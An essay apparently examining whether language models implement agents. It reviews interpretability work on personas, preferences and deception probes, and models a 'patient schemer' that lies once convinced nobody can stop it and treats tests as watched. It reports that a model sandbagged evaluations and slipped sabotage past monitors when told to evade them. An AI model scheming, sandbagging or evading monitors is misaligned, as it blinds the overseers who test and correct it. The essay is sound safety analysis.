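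We could also read the formula as a claim about the inside of the network, one of the meanings Nardo's reader suggested. In our example, the network would have to store the two characters' weights in its activations, at 0.75 and 0.25 after one "yes", and use them to compute the next answer. If we then set both weights to 0.5 without changing the text, the probability of another "yes" should fall from 0.75 to 0.6. A network that only counts previous answers and looks up the next probability has no such weights to change. But an unrestricted alignment map would let us find them there anyway, so the content of this claim depends on how we restrict the map.

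## Findings of characters inside language models, tested against the restrictions

We can't directly check whether a chatbot stores weights for a mixture of characters, because nobody has the right list of characters. But *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar check on small transformers trained on artificial text. The researchers knew exactly what had produced the text, so they could calculate what an ideal reader should believe at every point and look for those beliefs in the activations.

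### Beliefs about a process that we know exactly

Each text came from a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between a few hidden states and outputs a token with each move. One example outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. Suppose we start reading mid-cycle and first see a 0. It is either the regular 0 or the random digit. The random digit is 0 only half the time, so the regular 0 is twice as likely, and we should assign probability 2/3 to a regular 1 coming next. If the next digit is a 1, we know where we are in the cycle and that the digit after it will be random.

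Write $\eta$ for our probabilities, one for each hidden state, and $T^{(x)}$ for the table that gives the chance of writing token $x$ while moving from one state to another. After we read $x$, our new probabilities are

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, which a mixture of characters would also need. Shai and colleagues call $\eta$ a belief state.

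A belief state can hold more than a prediction of the next token. Before we read anything, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after we read "0 1", but now we also know that a 0 and a 1 will follow the random digit. A network that kept only its prediction for the next token would represent both cases the same way.

The main experiment used a process with three hidden states and three tokens. The belief states that a reader can reach, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on text from this process and fitted a linear map from its 64-number activations to the correct belief states. The mapped activations formed nearly the same fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so the network's design and starting weights don't explain it. It also appeared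 when they fitted the map to 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the best-fitting map put every point in the middle of the triangle.

For a second process, many of the 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token. The transformer still represented these states separately, although the map had to combine activations from all the transformer's layers to find them. Distances between the represented beliefs correlated much more strongly with distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) than with differences in next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

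This is good evidence that the network represents beliefs about the process. Shai and colleagues note that they did not directly test whether it updates them by Bayes' rule. The network might instead compute each belief from scratch using the whole text, like the transformer that finds the state of a light switch by counting presses. Even if it did update its beliefs, it wouldn't be running the process that produced the text. The process is in one state at a time and moves to the next at random, while the network assigns a probability to every state. Similarly, a network could assign a 90 percent probability to Crane being a schemer without scheming itself.

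Shai and colleagues mention a follow-up that found the same pattern of beliefs in recurrent networks. In another, a transformer with hand-chosen weights predicted the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Because a good predictor doesn't have to represent the beliefs linearly, it is more informative that the trained networks did.

These processes have at most five hidden states and three tokens. For ordinary language, Shai and colleagues expect the full set of beliefs to need more dimensions than a transformer's activations have, so the network would have to compress them. Nobody can calculate the correct beliefs for a country-house mystery, so researchers can't compare the activations with them.

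### Directions for traits and roles

With real language models, researchers start from text that shows the trait they are interested in. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method of Anthropic's *Persona vectors*. To find a vector for "evil", one prompt tells the model to be evil and another tells it to be harmless. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only coherent ones that show the intended trait. They average the activations over each set of answers and subtract:

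$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of a trait's vector $v$ to its activations while it writes. According to Marks and colleagues, the Anthropic study found vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and the same vectors were involved whether the trait came from a prompt or from further training.

This mapping is among the simplest possible. The vector is the difference between two averages, so it cannot contain a table like the one in the map from Sutter and colleagues' proof.

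In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, they generated 1,200 answers and averaged the model's activations over the answers that fitted the role. They then looked for the directions in which these averages differed most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 percent of the variation. In all three models, the main direction ran from bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant almost at the consultants' end. The "Assistant Axis" is a closely related direction, found by subtracting the average of the other roles from the assistant's average.

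These results are hard to compare with an untrained network, because an untrained network can't write a ghost's answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues came close by testing 17 checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-3, a model with 7 billion weights. They could extract usable vectors after 0.22 percent of the training, though humour barely worked even at the end. At earlier checkpoints, the text was incoherent or didn't show the trait, so they had nothing to average. They accept that the vectors may have existed before then. Because the method needs coherent text that shows the trait, its failure at the start of training doesn't show that an untrained network lacks the vectors.

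A better test would be to give an untrained network text that a trained one had written. Lu and colleagues did something similar when they gave the base version of Gemma answers that the chatbot version had written. The main directions came out nearly the same, which they take to suggest that the directions already exist in the base model. But answers written as a ghost and as a consultant use different words, so even a network with random weights would have different average activations for them. Lu and colleagues don't report in the main text how much of the pattern would survive in such a network.

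Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They took the axis from the chatbot versions of Gemma and Llama, added it to the activations of the base versions, and had those versions continue phrases such as "My job is to". The base models wrote more about being therapists and consultants and less about spiritual or religious purposes. A direction that only reflected differences in wording wouldn't have this effect.

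### Changing the activations

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports an intervention on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly in general. For example, after the OpenAI team trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, a user asked it for ten quick ways to make money, and its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

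The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside the models. They ranked the features by how much more active they had become, steered the model with the top thousand, and kept the ten that controlled the bad behaviour best. The strongest was feature 10, which is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed them. Its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the areas they examined. It rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, before their behavioural test detected any misalignment.

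The label "toxic persona" calls for some caution. Wang and colleagues interpreted the feature partly by reading the documents that activate it most, and Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks can look interpretable too. The steering results are better evidence. Luck wouldn't explain why the same few features worked in models trained on different kinds of bad advice, even though there were so many features to choose from that a few might seem to work by chance.

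Lu and colleagues used their axis to keep models in character. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation $h$ only if it falls too low along the axis $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position of $h$ along the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. The formula moves activations below $\tau$ up to $\tau$ and leaves the rest unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts that assign the model a dangerous role, with no loss on tests of ability. That figure probably overstates the effect slightly, since the researchers chose the best of many settings using the same kind of prompts. But capping also worked in separate conversations, including one in which Llama had come to encourage a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

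These effects would mean less if a large enough push in any direction produced them. *Many Are My Names* (2026) applied the same steering tests to random directions and to features from a sparse autoencoder. At three depths in the network, 69, 77 and 85 percent of the random directions had no clear effect, compared with 26, 26 and 21 percent of the features. Some random directions produced recognisable themes, such as burdens or simplification, but none produced the effects associated with the assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also ran controls with random and shuffled vectors.

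So more than one direction works, although most don't. The earliest vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, meaning they were more than 70 degrees apart, but they still steered the finished chatbot towards the same traits. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that vectors for roles such as a sceptic could rival a vector made specifically to control sycophancy, although the similarity between the two kinds was always below 0.17. The small part they share might still be responsible for some of the effect. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), Venkatesh and Kurapath have proved that steering vectors are not identifiable, which means roughly that the evidence doesn't determine a single correct one.

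We shouldn't speak of *the* evil direction, then. This ambiguity is much milder than Putnam's, though, because a great many directions don't work.

### Traits, characters and agents

The model uses these directions to write, but it is less clear that they represent characters. Wang and colleagues think that feature 10 stands for a simulated character with consistent traits. But several of their other nine features concern sarcasm, and one responds to scathing reviews. Each feature produces its own kind of bad behaviour. Feature 10 leads to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for satire does increase errors. These features sound to me more like tones of voice than people. Marks and colleagues report that the "evil" vector also breaks down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

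The Assistant Axis measures how far a role is from the assistant, but gives little information about which role it is. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" are about equally far away, but the demon role produced more harmful answers. Overall, the correlation between a model's position on the axis and its later harmful answers ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model.

A lasting character should also carry something over from one reply to the next. Lu and colleagues found that the user's last message alone explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message, and much less on where the model was before. We would expect this if the network infers from the text what kind of conversation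 it is in. It fits less well with a character that has its own state of mind, although each message also depends on the earlier conversation, so the two influences aren't fully separated.

We also learn little about a character's plan by steering along such a direction. If we added an "evil" vector while the model was writing Crane's scene, he might become nastier to the cook, but we still wouldn't know whether anything in the network connects the solicitor with the will. Lu and colleagues think that a single linear direction probably misses part of what makes up the assistant, and that some of it may be in the weights and never appear explicitly in the activations.

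### Values that control choices

A measure of how much a character likes something is closer to what an agent needs. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for one in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly had each model choose which of two tasks to do, gave each task the score that best explained these choices, and fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the scores.

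We can always find scores that restate what a system chose, so the map's performance on tasks not used to fit it matters. Its predictions correlated with the measured scores at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen on new tasks, and at 0.83 and 0.87 on topics left out of the fitting. A map fitted to a separate network that only encodes the text did worse, which suggests that the activations contain more than a description of the task.

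Gilg and colleagues then told Gemma to play an evil character. For the ordinary assistant, the map scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones on the same topics. For the evil character, it scored them 1.15 points higher. The map for the separate text encoder scored harmful tasks lower for both characters, by 3.23 points for the assistant and 1.01 for the evil character. So the direction they found with the assistant seems to represent how good a task is for whichever character the model is playing.

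The direction also controls which task Gemma chooses. The researchers added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, varying the strength and sign of the change. The probability of choosing the first task went from about 1 percent to about 99 percent, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. The same method worked for six other characters, for whom the probability ranged on average from about 5 to about 95 percent. In open-ended conversations, it seemed to make the evil character more evil but had no measurable effect of that kind on the assistant.

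One weakness is that the direction steered Gemma best at layer 23 but predicted its preferences best at layer 32, so the predictions may partly reflect something the network computes after the choice is largely settled. Another is that the map predicts the evil character's preferences with a correlation of only 0.243, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation, though assuming the evil character likes what the assistant likes does worse, at −0.146. Gilg and colleagues also consider whether the direction represents obedience to the prompt rather than liking. They answer that steering with it can make the model choose tasks that go against the character it has been told to play.

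Of all these findings, I think this one comes closest to showing part of an agent. Something in the network represents the value of an option, varies with the character, and determines the choice. But the options are the tasks themselves, so the model never has to work out which action would lead to a higher-valued task. The experiment therefore can't show a value and a belief combining to produce a choice.

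### The same questions for each study

The table compares the studies. All of the mappings are linear or simpler, and the weakest column is the one for untrained networks.

| Study | Mapping | Untrained network | Intervention | New inputs | What the network does, on this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai and colleagues | Linear map to correct beliefs | Pattern emerges only with training | Not tested | 80% of inputs kept for testing | Represents beliefs about a process |
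| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | Difference between two averages | Method can't run at the earliest checkpoints | Worked for four traits, humour only weakly | New prompts and later versions of the model | Represents a trait and uses it |
| Lu and colleagues | Difference between two averages | None in the main text | Worked | New conversations and base models | Represents likeness to the assistant and uses it |
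| Wang and colleagues | One autoencoder feature | None in the main text | Worked in both directions | Models trained on other bad advice | Represents a toxic manner and uses it |
| Gilg and colleagues | Linear map to preference scores | None in the main text, but controls with random directions and a text encoder | Worked in Gemma | New tasks, topics and characters | Represents how much a character likes a task and uses this to choose |

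Someone who believes that models contain agents can fairly say that these mappings have three features that Putnam's reading of a rock lacks. The mappings are too simple to contain the answers, they carry over to tasks, characters and even models that played no part in finding them, and changing the activations changes the behaviour as predicted. A defender could add that most of the methods search for one direction at a time, so they would be unlikely to detect a goal and a belief working together even if the network contained many such pairs. Marks and colleagues raise the related concern that researchers may mostly find representations that a model learned in pre-training, because those are easier to interpret, and miss stranger ones that arose later.

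A sceptic can accept every result in the table and still deny that the network runs an agent. A network that is good at writing characters would need to track how cruel the speaker is, how much he resembles an assistant and which option he would like. It could then use this information to write what such a speaker usually says. The results would be the same whether or not anything in the network reasons from the speaker's goals to his actions. The sceptic has the better argument for now, because the claim that the network runs an agent requires this further reasoning, and none of these studies tested for it.

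We could test it by extending Gilg and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a character in a story has to choose between a red door and a blue door, with a different task behind each. We use one fixed direction to change which task he prefers, and another, found with different stories, to change what he believes about the doors.

| Which task he prefers | What he believes is behind the red door | What an agent would choose |
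|---|---|---|
| The poem | The puzzle | Blue |
| The puzzle | The puzzle | Red |
| The poem | The poem | Red |
| The puzzle | The poem | Blue |

Starting from the first row, changing either the preference or the belief should move him from blue to red, and changing both should leave him at blue. If each intervention only made the word "red" more likely, making both would push him further towards red, so the last row requires the network to combine the preference and the belief. We would have to fix the directions before looking at these choices, because a flexible enough map could combine the two by itself. A network that passed this test with new doors, tasks and characters would be implementing at least a small decision of the kind agents make.

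### Agents at another level

Even then, we could ask whether the decision was the character's or, as in a novel, the writer's. In the "operating system" picture, Marks and colleagues imagine that the network has "persona submodules", which contain the logic for simulating characters and supply all the goal-directed behaviour in what it writes. This is a claim about how the network is built, and their evidence for it is that chatbots mostly reuse features from pre-training. In one study, under 1 percent of features were new. This shows that the network uses a shared set of features to represent the assistant and fictional characters, but nobody has yet found a persona submodule.

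Two observations count slightly against the rival picture of a single alien agent behind every character. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences shared by all the characters and found no clear sign of any. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. If one agent were always in charge, we might expect its goals to be visible in both cases, but it might also have no reason to care about these cases.

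Chalmers looks for the agent in the memory of a conversation rather than in the network's activations. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to his quasi-agents, and compares them with the office workers in the television series *Severance*, who have one set of memories at work and another at home. The comparison suits chatbots because the same weights can serve thousands of conversations that share no memories, and one conversation can move between machines and keep its memories.

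On this view, a researcher who studies a single pass through the network sees only one step in the life of a quasi-agent. That would help explain why the persona studies find traits and preferences but no complete agent. It could also explain how one direction can represent the preferences of both the assistant and an evil character, since the text of the conversation determines which is speaking.

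But whether chatbots have quasi-beliefs depends largely on what a quasi-belief requires. If it only has to make sense of what a chatbot writes, most chatbots will have quasi-beliefs whatever happens inside them, and we are again reading agents into behaviour. If it has to meet Chalmers's 1990s standard for implementation, we must find the parts that hold the belief and the desire and show that they combine. Those parts may now include the text as well as the activations.

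Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers focuses on the mechanics of conversations with language models and leaves out phenomenology, or what it is like, if anything, to be the entity at the other end. This would be a serious gap in a theory of minds, but it matters less for agency, because a system could have preferences and act on them without experiencing anything.

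Other philosophers would treat the speaker as fictional. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, connects our conversations with chatbots to make-believe, and also to how we learn from scientific instruments. If the speaker exists only in a shared pretence, the text creates him by depicting him, and no discovery about activations could show that he also existed outside the pretence. But we could still learn from such a discovery how reliable the instrument is and what would make it produce a different story.

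## What the problem changes in reasoning about risk from simulated agents

People can draw two opposite conclusions from how easily agents can be read into networks. They may conclude that talk of dangerous simulacra is empty because an agent can be read into anything, or that a network contains a schemer because one can be mapped onto it.

### Two opposite inferences

The dismissive argument goes like this:

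1. Under some mapping, any system implements an agent.
2. If a description fits every system under some mapping, we learn nothing by applying it to a particular system.
3. So we learn nothing from hearing that a model simulates a dangerous agent.

The first premise is roughly true if we permit every mapping, but the second is false. Brian Tomasik explains why in his essay *How to Interpret a Physical System as a Mind*, on the website Reducing Suffering. Any big enough lump of matter contains the shape of a table, if we mentally carve out the right molecules. We still know what someone means by "there is a table in the kitchen", because we keep the word "table" for things that need very little carving.

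In his other example, we use a model of a dog's brain to detect that its thirst signals are firing, so we can predict that the dog will go to its water bowl. We could also pick out some molecules in a wall and call their movements thirst, but this wouldn't help us predict where any molecule will go next. So a description that fits everything under some mapping can still be informative under a mapping we fix beforehand and use to make predictions.

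The alarmed argument starts from the same fact:

1. Some mapping matches a schemer's algorithm to this network.
2. A network contains every algorithm that we can map onto it.
3. So this network contains a schemer, and we should expect it to scheme.

By Theorem 1, the first premise is true of an idealised network whenever the schemer's algorithm gives the same outputs as the network and is small enough to fit in it. The second premise is the permissive definition that Geiger and colleagues were inclined to accept. But under that definition the network also contains an honest speaker with the same outputs, so we have no more reason to expect scheming than honesty.

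Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with both arguments. Let $E$ be the discovery that some unrestricted mapping finds a schemer in a network, and let "schemer" mean a network that really would scheme if it had the chance. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer} \mid E)}{P(\text{no schemer} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{no schemer})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{schemer})}{P(E \mid \text{no schemer})}$$

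If an unrestricted search succeeds whether or not the network would scheme, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The search's success then adds no reason to worry about the network and removes none of the good reasons someone already had.

### What each risk claim requires

Many warnings about simulated agents don't depend on what a network implements, so triviality arguments don't affect them.

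| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs will cause harm | The network writes certain text or commands | Tests of behaviour |
| A simulated agent treats the network around it as something to be gamed | The network implements the agent's goal and its beliefs about the network | Edits to the goal and the beliefs, separately and together |
| A detector has found a schemer in the activations | The detector would have found nothing in a network without one | Untrained networks, random labels and known examples of both kinds |
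| The model holds a certain number of agents or moral patients | Some rule settles which mappings count and when two of them pick out the same agent | Experiments, but only once we have chosen the rule |

Bereska and Gavves (2023) warn in *Taming Simulators* that sufficiently powerful agents generated inside a simulator could be dangerous, and they ask whether simulacra can "break out". Their example is a chatbot that convinced a Google engineer in 2022 that it was sentient and asked him for help. The chatbot only needed to write persuasive text to have this effect. The engineer would have reacted the same way whether the network implemented a prisoner who wanted to get out or continued the conversation as many science-fiction stories would.

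If a model with access to a company's bank account issues a command that empties it, the company loses the money whether or not the network implemented an agent that intended to steal. The company can cap payments, have someone approve large ones and test the model on many prompts without a theory of what it takes for a network to implement an agent.

### A character who games the network

Martín Soto has argued against taking reassurance, as some people do, from the idea that a language model only simulates agents. A simulated agent could treat the whole model as part of its environment, along with the outside world, and try to game it. For instance, it could behave deceptively so that the model keeps simulating it, or try to gain power outside the model. We would then have to worry about the boundary between the agent and the model as well as the one between the model and the world.

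Soto is right that calling an agent "simulated" doesn't make it safe. A pocket calculator simulated on a laptop still adds correctly, and a simulated schemer could still make good plans. But his argument applies only if the network implements the agent. Some formal work on this risk assumes this. Luke Marks's *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) classifies simulacra as programs from the start.

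Suppose Crane wants to stay in the story. The weights don't change while the network writes, so he can influence only the later text and any stored activations. Gaming the network therefore means choosing words that make it more likely to keep writing him. To do this on purpose, he needs a belief about how the network continues stories, and that belief has to combine with his wish to stay in the story to select his words.

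Text alone would be poor evidence of this. If Crane addresses the reader and begs not to be written out, he may only be doing what characters in playful novels do. Finding that he is hard to get rid of would not help either. A villain who never turns friendly again after revealing himself will persist because of the probabilities, just as a glider in the Game of Life keeps moving without trying to.

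We could separate these possibilities by adapting the test with the red and blue doors. We would vary whether Crane wants to stay in the story and whether he believes it drops dull characters or dishonest ones. If he wants to stay, he should become livelier under the first belief and more truthful under the second. If he wants to leave, each belief should have the opposite effect.

Soto accepts that the likelihood and timing of such an agent are empirical questions. He also grants that an agent inside a model has an extra barrier between itself and the world, which might make it less likely to get that far. He wouldn't rely on this, because the model's relation to the world seems to him much more complex than the agent's relation to the model, so the outer barrier is harder to game. That is a reasonable guess about an agent that already exists in the network, but it gives no reason to think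 one exists.

### The honest speaker and the patient schemer

The hardest case involves a model that has always behaved well. Let $t(x)$ be the truthful answer to a text $x$, and $l(x)$ the most useful lie. Let $o(x)$ be 1 if the text contains convincing proof that nobody can stop the model, and 0 otherwise. An honest speaker $H$ and a patient schemer $S$ then follow these rules:

$$H(x) = t(x), \qquad S(x) = \begin{cases} l(x) & \text{if } o(x) = 1 \\ t(x) & \text{if } o(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

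Suppose first that the schemer is so cautious that no text would convince it. Perhaps it demands a proof longer than the network can read. Then $o(x)$ is 0 for every possible input, and the two algorithms always give the same answer. Inputs include web pages and the results of commands, since the network receives these as text too. So as long as nobody changes the network, both algorithms predict that it will tell the truth for ever, even if we put it in charge of a power station. (If a program draws tokens at random, the algorithms must also agree on the probabilities.)

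Both algorithms also pass the swap test of Sutter and colleagues. That test copies only values that the network produces for some input. Here $o$ is always 0, so no swap can set it to 1, and the part of the schemer that lies never runs.

The two descriptions can still lead us to expect different things if someone retrains the network. Suppose developers find the model too sceptical and train it to accept weaker evidence. The honest speaker would become more gullible, while the schemer might now accept some text as proof that nobody can stop it and begin to tell lies that nobody trained it to tell. The network's actual response would show which description was the better guide.

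They can also differ in how they respond to internal edits. If we set $o$ to 1, the schemer should lie, whereas the honest speaker has no such variable. But we would have to find $o$ first, and we usually find a variable by comparing activations for texts where it has different values, which we can't do if it is always 0. If we instead searched for any pattern of activations that produces a lie, we would probably find one in an honest network as well. The third possible difference is in moral status, if that depends on a network's internal organisation as well as its behaviour.

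Now suppose the two algorithms agree only on the inputs that someone has tested. The schemer is less cautious, and one text in 100,000 convinces it. If the developers test 10,000 texts drawn at random from ordinary use, the chance that they miss every one of these is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.905$$

They would most likely see no lies. If the model then handles ten million conversations a day, and one in 100,000 is such a text, it will lie in about a hundred of them each day. Even this calculation is optimistic, because a schemer that recognises tests would treat every test as a text where someone can still stop it.

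In this version, the schemer's danger lies in ordinary behaviour that nobody has seen yet but that the right text would expose. Evidence about how the network generalises can help us find that text. Suppose researchers find a variable that tracks how closely people are watching the model, and confirm this on new texts. They could then look for realistic texts that push the variable further than any test has, and run the model on those next. The mapping can be useful in this way without proving that the network contains a schemer.

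Small-scale evidence suggests that networks with similar test scores can differ internally. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the opposite order, and both then received identical training on all ten. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks came within 0.2 percentage points of each other's accuracy, with both at 97 percent or higher. They still disagreed on about 3 percent of the images, and their activations remained measurably different. In a separate run with five pairs, the difference persisted after 50,000 steps of shared training.

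Mutlu then froze the networks and trained a new classifier on the activations of each. With 50 examples per digit, the classifiers did 0.58 points better on average for one training order than for the other. With 500 examples, the gap was 0.09 points. So networks with nearly equal scores can differ slightly in how well a classifier trained on their activations learns from a few examples. The networks are tiny and the effects are small, but they show that good test scores don't guarantee that two networks will agree on new inputs or respond alike to new training.

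### Detectors that find too much or too little

A deception detector maps a model's activations to a verdict, and its designers must decide how flexible to make that mapping. If it is flexible enough to find a schemer in a network with random weights, it will also find one in honest models, so a positive verdict will be weak evidence of deception. But a mapping that is too strict will miss schemers whose goals are stored in a form it doesn't allow.

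Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, suggest how much a strict detector could miss. They trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in the activations of Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion weights, but exceeded 90 percent accuracy on the best of the larger ones. They then removed the direction they had found, looked for another, and repeated this until none were left. They found 20 in a small Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models.

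A detector that uses only one of these directions might therefore miss deception that shows up along another, and erasing one direction leaves the rest in place. Many directions can carry information about the same thing, or about different topics and styles of deceptive writing, so finding nearly a hundred directions in the larger models does not show that those models contain nearly a hundred schemers.

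Even a simple probe with an excellent score can produce mostly false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe on tool-use runs by Google's Gemini, some of which involved falsification. Given one run with falsification and one without, the probe scores the first higher about 98 percent of the time. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 percent of the runs with falsification, but at 1 percent it caught only 18.9 percent.

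Suppose that 100 runs in 100,000 contain falsification, and that the false-alarm rates apply to whole runs. The second assumption is generous, because a long run has many turns and each could set off a false alarm.

| False-alarm rate | Runs with falsification caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
| 1% | 19 | 999 | 1.9% |

The stricter threshold halves the false alarms but loses two-thirds of the real cases, so each alarm is less likely to be real. A detector like this could help people decide which runs to read, but an alarm alone wouldn't justify claiming that a model had schemed.

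The experiment also shows why we need to distinguish representing something from implementing it. The activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the text of Gemini's runs. Whatever computation led Gemini to falsify something took place in Gemini, so the probe can't have detected it. The probe detected GLM-4.7-Flash's representation of the falsification. That may be enough for a monitor, but it would be a mistake to report it as the discovery of a schemer inside Gemini.

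To measure either kind of error, we need examples that definitely contain a schemer and examples that definitely don't. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples. They define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve something, and much deception is simpler. In their example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may have learned only that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. We could learn more by checking whether it stops whining when its owner is obviously sceptical.

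Smith and colleagues describe a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe other applicants more critically. This could be a plan to fool the monitor or a habit of describing some people harshly. Smith and colleagues would guess that it is a habit, given how narrow the training was, but they say it needs further investigation. If we label the case "scheming" or "honest" before this is settled, we may penalise a detector that classified it correctly.

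They recommend changing the situation slightly to see whether the deception responds to what its target believes. In Crane's case, we could let Lord Ashby hear from the solicitor directly. If the network still has Crane claim that the visit is off, it is probably repeating a stock line. If Crane changes his story, a stock line becomes less likely, but role-play remains a plausible explanation because a novelist would change the story too. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character is being strategically deceptive. This is a serious problem for detectors, because researchers often get their examples of deception by asking a model to play a part.

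### Less help from written reasoning

The chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, has been an easier source of evidence than activations because we can read it without an alignment map. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught and could sometimes get sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

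These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they are evidence that it can do so, not that it would do so without being told. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and says that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol did. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

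Astra also uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times and so can take more steps without writing them down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself being opaque than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

If written reasoning becomes less informative, researchers will have to rely more on evidence from activations, even though that evidence will be no more reliable and may be harder to check. Smith and colleagues discuss labelling examples of deception by reading the chain of thought, which they consider sound for the models of 2025 but perhaps not for later ones. If a model left its plans out of its written reasoning, researchers would label its deceptive responses as honest and train their detector to ignore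 them.

### Counting moral patients

A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. If a network's status as a moral patient depends on which computations it implements, the freedom to choose a mapping from activations to computations becomes an ethical problem. The same activations might implement a frightened butler under one mapping and a narrator who feels nothing under another.

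Tomasik would use every interpretation at once. Write $p$ for a physical system, $i$ for an interpretation, $c(p,i)$ for the computation that the interpretation finds, and $V$ for the moral value of that computation. He proposes that the value of the system is

$$\sum_i w(p,i)\, V(c(p,i))$$

where the weights $w$ add up to 1. An interpretation gets more weight if it is simple, if the system's transitions are reliable, and if the system would also have behaved correctly with other inputs. To measure simplicity, he suggests a weight proportional to $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that carries out the interpretation.

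Suppose there are only two interpretations of a scene in which Crane fears discovery, and we weight them only by simplicity. The frightened butler has a value of −100 and takes 20 bits to find, while the unfeeling narrator has a value of 0 and takes 10 bits. The butler's weight is then 1/1,025, and the scene has a value of about −0.1. If the model writes a million such scenes, the total equals the suffering of about 976 butlers who are certainly frightened. But if we write the program in another language, in which the butler takes only 15 bits and the narrator still takes 10, the total rises to about 30,300, even though we have learned nothing new about the network.

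Tomasik accepts that such judgments are partly up to us, since he thinks consciousness is something we attribute to physical systems rather than an extra ingredient in them. He also acknowledges that, under his weights, very simple computations might outweigh all the people and animals in the world because they are so easy to find everywhere. He is willing to consider that they do.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* records a reply from Luke Muehlhauser, then a research analyst there. Muehlhauser agrees that consciousness has no sharp boundary, but thinks a system counts for nothing unless it has certain features that interact in the right way. He argues by analogy that an electron isn't even slightly furniture, and that someone who loves brutalist architecture has no reason to be slightly fond of sea slugs. He calls Tomasik's position a special case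 of "pan-everythingism about everything". Tomasik answers that tiny amounts can matter when the numbers are enormous, as with the roughly $10^{80}$ electrons in the universe.

For language models, Muehlhauser's approach seems more useful, because it lets us say that a particular network contains no moral patient. Once someone specifies the features, researchers can also look for them. Muehlhauser wouldn't care morally about a giant look-up table that behaved like a human brain, however many steps it took, so on his view two systems with the same behaviour can differ in moral status.

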